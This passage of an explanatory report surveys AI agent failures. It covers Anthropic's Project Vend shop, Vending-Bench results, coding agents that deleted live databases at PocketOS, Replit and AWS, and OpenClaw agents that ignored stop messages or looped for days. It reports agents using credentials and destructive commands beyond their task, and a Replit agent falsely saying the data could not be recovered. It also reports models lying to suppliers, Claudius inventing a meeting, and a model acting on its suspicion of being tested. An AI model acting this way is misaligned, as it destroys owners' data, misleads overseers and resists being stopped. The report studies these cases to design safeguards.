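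### The refrigerator in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and talked to its customers, mostly Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs staff filled the refrigerator and, unknown to the agent, also played the wholesaler.

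The shop lost money. After an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very heavy metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and sold them at a loss. Customers persuaded it to give them discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a cube. It also missed easy profits. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

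An employee asked Claudius why it offered staff a 25 per cent discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another company to restock the shop. During the night it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that an AI model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many e-mails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day and recorded a meeting with security that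 had never taken place. According to this record, it learned at the meeting that someone had altered it to believe it was human as a joke. After that it went back to normal work.

Anthropic does not know what set the episode off or why it ended. The recovery offers little reassurance, because the agent's confusion began with a conversation it had invented, and it explained the confusion away with a meeting it had also invented. An owner who saw only that the agent was working normally again would have had no reason to suspect that its notes were still wrong.

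### A second agent as manager

By the end of 2025, the shop rarely had a week in which it lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, credits several changes made at about the same time. Claudius now ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a customer database and a web browser, could collect payment before ordering, and could always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It could not pay suppliers, so a person had to be involved in every purchase. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes.

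Another agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's manager, responsible for setting sales targets and approving financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item. Some nights the two agents drifted from business into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite its manager.

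Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many weaknesses. Suppose an agent makes a bad offer in 10 per cent of deals, and a manager with unrelated weaknesses misses 10 per cent of the bad offers. Then 1 per cent of deals go wrong. If the same arguments persuade both of them, the figure stays close to 10 per cent, however carefully the manager reads each request.

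People had to catch what both agents missed. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. A colleague then pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Both corrections came from customers who happened to know better and said so in the chat, which few shops could rely on.

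### Simulations and shops in 2026

Newer models do much better in the simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives the agent a full year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, starting from the same $500. The scoring has changed, so this figure is not directly comparable with those of 2025. Andon Labs observes, though, that the leading models tend to keep working at a steady rate all year, whereas every model in the first study used its tools less over time.

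An agent's score in a simulation may depend on whether it takes the simulation seriously. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item from November on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The model recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper and spent the simulated year suspecting that it was being tested. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and customers' complaints were exam questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Many of its suspicions were right, but acting on them hurt the business.

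AI agents still struggle to run real shops. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna hired two people but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, then persuaded one of them to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports other problems, including that price tags were missing and that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local newspaper's assessment that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The rent is $7,500 a month according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or about $250 a day, compared with $2 a day for the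 simulated vending machine. Andon Labs' founders did not expect the shop to make much money and say they want to monitor every interaction and learn from the traces.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A model that can explain profit margins may still sell tungsten cubes below cost, either because it lacks information it needs or because it doesn't apply information it has while pursuing a task. An agent can learn from training that a shop must charge more than it pays, but it has to check the invoice to find out what a particular cube cost.

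Some failures clearly involved missing facts. Haiku missed the arrival of its goods because it never checked again. Claudius quoted prices for cubes without looking up their cost, and the second phase addressed this with an inventory system that displayed costs. The onion contract is harder to classify. The agents dropped the plan once an employee mentioned the law, but the law may already have been in their training data.

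The discount codes look more like a case of knowledge that Claudius had but didn't use, since it had stated the right conclusion before it went back to offering them. It could also have forgotten its decision, because its full history did not fit into its memory and it relied on notes. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar lapse by Luna, which dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the attendance policy that Luna itself had written. When an agent recites a rule after breaking it, as some coding agents have done, this shows only that it can produce the rule when asked.

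Anthropic suspects a third influence, which is that the models' training to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, this would be another case of an agent not using what it knew, here because trying to be helpful competed for its attention.

An experimenter could separate the explanations by saving a run just before a mistake and restarting it many times from that point. Some restarts would continue unchanged, some would give the agent a general instruction to review the situation without any new facts, and the rest would give it the fact it had overlooked. The experimenter would also give a fresh copy of the model the same information, but no shop to run, and ask what a sensible shopkeeper would do. If the fresh copy answers wrongly, the model lacks the knowledge. If it answers correctly, and the general instruction is enough to correct the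 running agent, the agent had the knowledge but was not using it.

A simpler first step would be to sort past mistakes by what information the agent had in its context. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) already sorts false statements about prices this way. It counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. By the same rule, an agent that restocks too early has failed to use a fact only if an e-mail or a stock count in its context showed that the goods had not arrived.

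On the present evidence, unused knowledge seems to explain the discounts, and much of what followed the late deliveries, better than missing knowledge does. The success of Anthropic's compulsory checks supports this only weakly, because Anthropic also changed the model and the tools. If the model lacks the knowledge, a second copy acting as a monitor will miss the problem too, but if the knowledge is merely unused, a copy that isn't trying to sell anything might notice what the shopkeeper overlooks. Seymour Cash was a poor test of that idea because it had its own revenue targets and spent its nights talking to the agent it was supposed to supervise.

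### What an ordinary shopkeeper could have watched

Someone who had run a shop could have spotted most of these failures without knowing anything about AI. Watching the cash balance would have been a poor way to catch them in the simulation, because an alarm set at $490 might have gone off in both Sonnet's failed run and its most successful one. The failed run apparently lost only $24 of the starting $500, since the agent's late tally put the remaining money at $476, the same as the model's lowest final net worth. In the most successful run, Sonnet finished with no more cash than it started with because it had put its money into stock.

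Sales are a better sign. A machine that has sold nothing for several days needs a visit, whatever the agent's explanation, and the visitor would find it empty. *AutoVend* (2026), a study of agents that operate vending machines, points out that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, but the owner can check the storage room without knowing why sales stopped.

A check at the till can easily catch prices below cost if it covers what the customer finally pays. For example, a cube that cost the shop $65 and is priced at $80 sells for $60 after a 25 per cent discount, a loss of $5. A later refund or store credit increases the loss. In the second phase of Project Vend, counting only discounts would have shown an 80 per cent improvement, even though refunds tripled.

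Checking for repeated messages would have exposed the worst runs early. A rule that the agent must stop and ask a person after its third unanswered e-mail to the same address would have caught Haiku within days, before it was setting one-second deadlines. The owner should probably also see any e-mail to the FBI before it is sent. The software around the model could apply both rules, as with the staff list.

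Outcome measures miss harm that falls on someone other than the owner. Andon Labs' September report ranks GPT-6 Sol, with an average balance of $14,428, second to GPT-6 Astra. Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not been charged for. In one of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, the agent told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for soda, when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the invented price. An owner who checked only her margins would have seen a good result. To discover the lie, she would have had to compare the agent's e-mails with its invoices or hear from the supplier. A high score did not require such conduct, since Andon Labs found no lies by the top-ranked Astra.

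A measure can also improve because the business is getting worse. Andon Labs has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave a cheerful account of its start, but by November the café had still not made a profit, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese report. Over the summer, Mona had noticed that the café was throwing away unsold pastries and stopped ordering fresh food. This ended the waste, but the only food left was a chocolate ball in a plastic wrapper. A barista described office workers and families coming in at lunchtime, asking for something to eat and leaving. He could see the problem every day, but Mona did the ordering. Customers who tried to complain to Mona on the wall telephone heard the opening hours.

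## Coding agents that deleted live data: PocketOS and similar incidents

A coding agent can delete a company's records in seconds, and recovering them depends on arrangements people made long before. The café in Stockholm, by contrast, could have fixed its menu any morning by ordering fresh food again. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and keeping track of their vehicles.

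### One command

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to his post, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes without affecting customers, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's software.

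To do that it needed an API token. An API lets programs send commands to a service, and a token works like a password for those commands. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web addresses, but Railway accepted it for every other command too, including deletion. The agent sent a single command to delete the volume, which also held the live data. Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the backups disappeared with the data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

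Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation e-mails.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its engineer Abdelwahab, confirms that Railway received a valid request with an account-wide token and immediately deleted a live volume. The other details come from Crane, including the task, the mismatched credential, the search through the files and the instructions the agent had received. His post reproduces the deletion command and the agent's later explanation, but not the trace that led up to them. It also doesn't mention whether PocketOS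 had allowed Cursor to run commands without asking. *Empty Pockets*, a critical commentary in The Daily WTF, assumes that the team had switched such protections off, but gives no evidence.

### Half an hour's work after a two-day wait

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours, but in Crane's post, 30 hours is how long ago the deletion had happened. By the time he wrote it, his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. He announced the recovery on Sunday, so the remaining records were unavailable for roughly two days.

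Railway says it recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The evidence for this is the two companies' own statements, but Crane had been publicly attacking Railway the day before and had little reason to flatter it. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, wrote in May that PocketOS had restored its database from the three-month-old backup, which probably describes the situation before Sunday.

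Crane told ABC News that Cooper "got our data restored within 30 minutes" once he knew about the problem (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the request. If someone had started the same repair when Crane first raised the alarm, the data would have been back about 40 minutes after the deletion. The agent caused the loss, but confusion in Railway's support queue accounts for most of the time rental firms spent without their records.

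Cooper blamed both a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and an old part of Railway's API that lacked the company's usual delay before deletion. Railway has since added the delay to that part. ABC News reported that Cursor and Anthropic did not reply to its requests for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company.

### What the agent did not ask

Each step towards the deletion depended on something the agent had not checked. The assumptions in the table are inferences from its actions.

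| Step | What the agent assumed | What a careful engineer would have asked | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential in staging does not match | Deleting a volume is a reasonable way to fix it | Why doesn't it match, and does the repair require deleting anything? | A block on deletions outside the agent's control |
| The agent finds a token in another file | It may use any token that works | Who created this, and for what? | A narrower token, or one stored out of the agent's reach |
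| The agent sends the deletion command | Only staging uses the volume | What else is stored there? | Confirmation from a person who can see what the volume contains |
| Railway carries out the command | The loss will be small or repairable | Where is the latest backup, and has anyone tried restoring it? | A delay before deletion, or backups that the token cannot reach |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been limited. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but that the process of creating a token had not made the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's author tried it and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. PocketOS could therefore have limited the token to one environment, but not to one kind of action. A token that worked only in staging would have stopped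 the agent. But a token for managing the live service's web addresses has to work in the live environment, where it could also have deleted the database. To make such a token safe, Railway would have had to let customers restrict it to managing web addresses.

PocketOS could also have kept the token where the agent could not read it. That would have prevented the deletion regardless of Railway's permissions, unless the agent had found another token.

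### A delay, a second copy or a second person

Railway allowed users to undo a deletion, but only if it was made in certain ways. When someone deleted a volume on Railway's website, the system waited 48 hours before erasing it, so the owner could still cancel. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes how the software calculates a deletion date and marks the volume accordingly. The old API command skipped this procedure. Knight Capital's price check had a similar gap, since it ignored orders that arrived before the market opened.

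A delay works if someone discovers the mistake before it runs out:

detection delay + time to cancel < waiting period.

Crane noticed the deletion within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would almost certainly have saved the data at PocketOS. The delay would help less with an archive that nobody opens until the end of the financial year. In that case, the hosting company would have to tell the owner about the pending deletion, preferably not through the kind of e-mail that staff have learned to ignore, as they had at Knight.

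Separate backups protect against mistakes that people discover late. Crane concludes that Railway stored volumes and their backups in the same place because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that the command made the customer's backups look unavailable and that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. A backup at another site is little help if the token that deletes the original can also delete the backup. If PocketOS had regularly practised restoring a backup, it might also have learned earlier that its newest usable copy was three months old.

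Crane first demands a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or e-mail. Making the agent type the volume's name would be useless, because an agent can do that. The Daily WTF objects that most cloud services don't offer such confirmations in their APIs and treat a valid credential as proof of intent. A practical reason is that many legitimate deletions come from scheduled programs that run when nobody is around to answer. A delay suits those programs better, since it lets the work continue and gives a person time to object. Confirmation is more useful for actions that a delay can't make reversible, such as giving a secret to another company.

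The person who confirms a deletion must also be able to see what data could be lost. The command identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", from which a reader could not tell whether customers depended on it. If Cursor had shown Crane only the command and asked for approval, he might have assumed, like the agent, that this was a staging volume. Railway's system was better placed to add that the volume held live data.

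### Why watching the agent would have been too late

At the reading speed of 240 words a minute used earlier, a person can read 36 words in nine seconds. Even a much faster reader would have had trouble intervening in time, because Crane describes the deletion as a single call to Railway. Pausing the agent after it sent the call would not have cancelled the call.

The last chance to intervene came before those nine seconds, while the agent was looking for a token. An overseer watching the screen would have seen it opening files, which coding agents do much of the time. To recognize the danger, the overseer would have had to know that this file was irrelevant to the task, notice that it contained a token and guess how the agent would use it. A more reliable safeguard is for the software around the model to hold a command until it is checked. A later section compares human reviewers with an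 automated check at that point.

In a similar incident, Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses, was using Claude Code to update a new website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that everything seemed normal until he realised that the agent had begun destroying his live site, including a database with years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the real parts from duplicates that were safe to remove. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services (AWS), restored the data within a day.

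Grigorev had been using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform can list the changes it will make before making any of them, so a person can review them without hurrying. Grigorev says he delegated this step to the agent too, which removed his last layer of safety. He later added backups in more places, a daily test of restoring from them, and settings in Terraform and at AWS that block deletion, but Chandler points out that none of these precautions changed the agent.

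### The confession

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data. It replied that it had guessed, had not checked whether the volume was shared, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing", and many news reports repeated its answer.

The Daily WTF argues that the agent's apology explains nothing. A language model answers a question like Crane's by producing a plausible continuation of the text it is given, which here included the rules, the question and presumably the deletion command. Anyone who read the same text could have written the same apology. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* links the apology's tone to the obsequiousness of ordinary chatbots.

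That the agent was accepting blame makes the explanation seem more candid, as it would with a person. To count as evidence of why the agent acted, though, the confession would have to be more likely under one explanation than under another. Suppose there are two candidates. Either the agent believed that only staging used the volume, or it never considered who else used it and simply wanted the obstacle out of the way. An engineer who is equally unsure between them now reads that the agent "guessed". If the agent would write this in 90 per cent of cases under the first explanation and in 80 per cent under the second, the probability of the first rises from 50 per cent to

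0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent.

These figures are invented, but the difference matters in practice to the engineer. Labelling the volume "live customer data" would probably correct a mistaken belief about it, but might do little to stop an agent that was not considering the consequences at all.

PocketOS could test how much the confession adds to the log by giving the log to a model that had no part in the deletion and asking it to explain the action in the first person. If the second model confesses in much the same words, the first confession contains nothing that was not already in the log. PocketOS could also easily check some of the confession's claims against the trace, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation.

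The confession may even suggest the wrong fix. The longest rule the agent quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume at Railway is not a git command, so the agent had not literally broken this rule. It stretched the rule's meaning when it apologised. An engineer who took the apology at face value would conclude that the agent had ignored a clear prohibition, when the written rules may never have mentioned storage. Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on the confession, and it matches Foster's advice to put the limits outside the agent.

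### A freeze that existed only in writing

Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it to an agent, had a similar failure in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

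When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing what looked like an empty database. This explanation is weak evidence, for the same reasons as the PocketOS confession, and because people use the word "panicked" in apologies. The agent also told him Replit could not roll the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried anyway, and the rollback worked.

The false statement about recovery was more dangerous than a doubtful account of motives, because an owner might act on it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started again with an empty database while a usable copy still existed. PocketOS was in a similar position for two days, although in that case Railway's own website made the backups look unavailable. After a deletion, an owner should try the restore function and ask the hosting company before believing any person or agent who says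 the data is gone.

The freeze failed because it was only a message in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the database. If Replit's software had enforced the freeze, the agent would have lost that permission until Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the code. The next section describes a similar weakness in messages that tell an agent to stop.

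### Amazon's coding tool and the thirteen-hour outage

Both sides in the PocketOS incident agree that the agent sent the command, but Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether an AI tool should count as the cause of a December 2025 AWS outage.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which would normally have been compulsory. Amazon employees also told the newspaper about a second incident, involving another tool,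 Amazon Q Developer. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In its published reply, Amazon attributed the December interruption to user error, a role with misconfigured permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless a user changes that setting. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon (*Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*). AWS has since begun requiring peer review for access to live systems.

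The two accounts differ less than the argument suggests. Amazon accepts that the engineer's permissions were too broad, and it does not deny in its published reply that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Its point about permissions is sound, since an engineer with the same access could have deleted it too. But that doesn't show whether an engineer would have chosen to. Amazon could investigate this by comparing how many destructive changes agents and people with equal permissions make per thousand repairs. It told the press that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but did not publish such a comparison. Neither account explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment despite its default setting. Someone may have approved the deletion or turned the prompts off, and these would call for different remedies.

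In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In the incident that did involve a tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon's version is right, the agent took no action itself, and the engineer who made the change was free to refuse. Asking the engineer for approval again would probably have made no difference, but a warning that the wiki page was out of date might have.

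## OpenClaw agents that did not stop

Jason Lemkin's freeze on Replit failed because it was only a message, and a message telling an agent to stop can fail for the same reason. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched her agent delete her e-mail and could not stop it by message.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. He first published it in November 2025 under another name. A user installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and gives it access to e-mail, calendars and files. The user sends the agent instructions through a messaging app. OpenClaw keeps running between messages and can start scheduled jobs while its owner is asleep.

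### The inbox deletion

Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and came to trust it because it worked well there, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then let it work on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog.

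The agent started deleting anyway. One of its commands, labelled "Nuclear option", would move all e-mails older than 15 February to the trash, except those on a list to keep. Another included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and ended its processes by hand. *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, on the news aggregator Particle.news, puts the number of deleted e-mails in the hundreds.

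Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation approaches that limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary and the model continues from there. Yue said her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction disappeared in the process.

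Suppose, with invented figures, that the window holds 200,000 tokens and each e-mail the agent examines adds 400. A test inbox of 100 e-mails takes up 40,000 tokens and never triggers compaction, so weeks of success on it are no evidence about whether the instruction would survive being summarised. An inbox of 5,000 would fill the window ten times, and the instruction would have to survive a summary each time. If each summary has a 95 per cent chance of preserving it, the chance that it survives all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

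The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as her report. She could check it, because OpenClaw saves each summary and keeps the full conversation on disk. If the summary from that evening still contains her instruction, the agent disregarded a rule it could read, and a better summary would not have helped. According to Particle.news, the agent later acknowledged violating her instructions. That doesn't show that the summary kept her instruction, since Yue may have repeated it when she complained, or the agent may have looked it up in the saved conversation.

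When OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it now copies the current request, up to a certain length, into the summary and carries that copy over into later compactions. If the essential facts don't fit, it uses a shorter version that its documentation calls "deliberately lossy", and older requests may still drop out. A designer can also keep standing rules apart from the conversation and add them to every prompt, as Cloudflare does in its tools for building agents.

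In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) points out that Yue's instruction was itself the oversight mechanism, and that the software did not treat it as durable. But even a durable instruction works only if the agent follows it. An agent that suggests deletions needs permission to read e-mail but not to delete it. With read-only access, Yue's agent could not have deleted any e-mail, even after losing the instruction.

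### Why the stop messages failed

A message from Yue's phone becomes part of the prompt for the next round of the action loop, alongside the inbox listings and the agent's plan to clear everything old. The message can influence the model's next decision, but the model may give it too little weight.

A user's message may also arrive late. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the model by default now receives a new message only after the running tool call has finished. The software then skips any calls still waiting, but if the model requested several calls in parallel, all of them run first. An older default held messages until the whole run was over and then delivered them together. It still appears in the documentation of openskynet, a program derived from OpenClaw. If Yue's installation used the older default, the model would not have read "Do not do that" until it had finished clearing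 the inbox.

OpenClaw did have a way to stop a run without going through the model. The software checked each incoming message and ended the run if the whole message was "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". This old list of words appears in a change to OpenClaw's code, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. None of Yue's three commands matched the list. If her version used it, the single word "stop" would probably have worked where her longer messages failed.

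The change added "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw" to the list. OpenClaw (2026), the release notes for version 2026.2.24, also mentions "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages. The Openclaw Newsletter announced this version on 25 February, two days after Yue's post. The version she was using is unknown, but the expanded list covers all three of her commands, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

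Any such list will have gaps, and the added phrases do not include "Stop deleting my e-mails". Matching has to be strict because "Stop the newsletter on Thursday" is an ordinary instruction that should not shut down the agent. A stop button works without interpreting a message. OpenClaw has one in its web interface, but Yue was writing from a messaging app. OpenClaw's stop commands also report whether the run ended, while a request in ordinary language, according to the documentation, "does not confirm that the active turn stopped".

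The staff at Knight Capital spent most of the 45 minutes trying to work out what was wrong. Yue knew by 6:01 that she wanted the agent to stop, so most of her delay was the time it took to stop it. At a hypothetical rate of one e-mail a second, she would have lost 120 e-mails in the two minutes between her first command and her last, before she reached the computer.

### What an external stop leaves unfinished

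An external stop, which bypasses the model, can still leave a mess, because it may take effect in the middle of a task.

| External stop | What it ends | What it can leave half-finished |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The action loop on that computer | A half-sorted inbox, with no note of where the agent had got to, and background programs that keep running |
| Withdrawing credentials | The agent's access to one service | A meeting cancelled in the calendar, when the agent can no longer e-mail the participants |
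| Step limit | The run, after a set number of tool calls | Files copied to a new folder but not yet removed from the old one |
| Time limit | The run, after a set period | A long backup that was nearly complete |
| Spending limit | Further purchases or calls to the model | A trip with a flight but no hotel |

Yue was able to end the process because she was close to the computer. She might also have been able to withdraw the agent's access to her mail account from her phone. The agent would then have received error messages, but the loop would have continued. An agent that loses access this way may look for another credential, as the one at PocketOS did.

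None of these stops restores what the agent has already deleted, and ending the process may leave some of what the agent started still running. Similarly, according to OpenClaw's documentation, if a user interrupts an agent that is waiting for a background command, the agent stops waiting but the command keeps running. The owner should also check for programs and scheduled jobs that the agent has set up. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause, by contrast, left every order in place.

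The usual limits would have done little to help Yue. Calute, another program for running agents, allows 25 tool calls per turn by default. If each call moved twenty e-mails to the trash, the agent could still delete 500, and a single command could remove far more. A spending limit would hardly have helped, because deleting e-mail costs almost nothing. A limit on deletions would have worked much better, and it should have been set to zero because the agent was only supposed to make suggestions.

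Time limits also interrupt useful work. OpenClaw stopped applying its default time limit to background jobs because the limit was ending jobs that legitimately took a long time. A user can still set a limit for a particular job, but has to think of it beforehand.

### The agents that talked for nine days

An agent can also keep going because another agent keeps answering it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory environment and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks working with them and trying to break them. Each agent had its own always-on virtual machine and could send e-mail, run commands and edit its own instruction files. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

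Every agent had an owner with administrative control, but other participants could also give it instructions, mostly through the chat service Discord. OpenClaw prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. This and other scheduled jobs often failed, and people initiated most of what the agents did. Shapira and colleagues wanted to learn which failures were possible and did not estimate how often they occur.

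The idea of testing for loops came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took down one of them, Flux. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

The researchers next tried to produce a real loop, but some attempts failed. When someone asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it waited about three minutes and stopped. In another attempt, another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for messages from a second copy of itself, but cleared up the confusion after about six minutes.

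One exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. It began when a participant who was not the owner asked Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question, so every reply called for another. The two also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for Ash's messages.

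At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. The real bill may have been higher if the 60,000 counts only the messages, since a model usually rereads the conversation before each reply. Even so, the jobs the agents left running are probably a bigger concern than the conversation. In a different attempt, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and be hard to stop, but it did not stop the two programs it had already started.

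The owner intervened after more than a week, but Shapira and colleagues do not explain what prompted this. The participant who set up the exchange knew about it from the start, so the nine days are poor evidence of how long an unsuspecting owner would take to notice. The false alarm suggests that such exchanges are hard to judge from outside. An owner shut down an agent over a conversation that a person was directing, while the self-sustaining exchange ran for over a week.

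Ash could not reliably stop itself either. During an argument about privacy, it announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever someone new addressed it. Each incoming message started another turn, and Ash had no way to mute the channel. Its owner could have removed it from the conversation at any time.

### Three ways to end an exchange

Suppose a hotel and a travel agency each have an e-mail agent instructed to answer every message. The hotel's agent confirms a booking, the agency's agent thanks it, the hotel's agent replies that it was a pleasure, and the agency's agent thanks it again. If each reply takes 30 seconds, they will exchange 1,440 messages in twelve hours.

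How long such an exchange lasts depends on the probability *p* that a message gets an answer. Counting the first message, the average number of messages is

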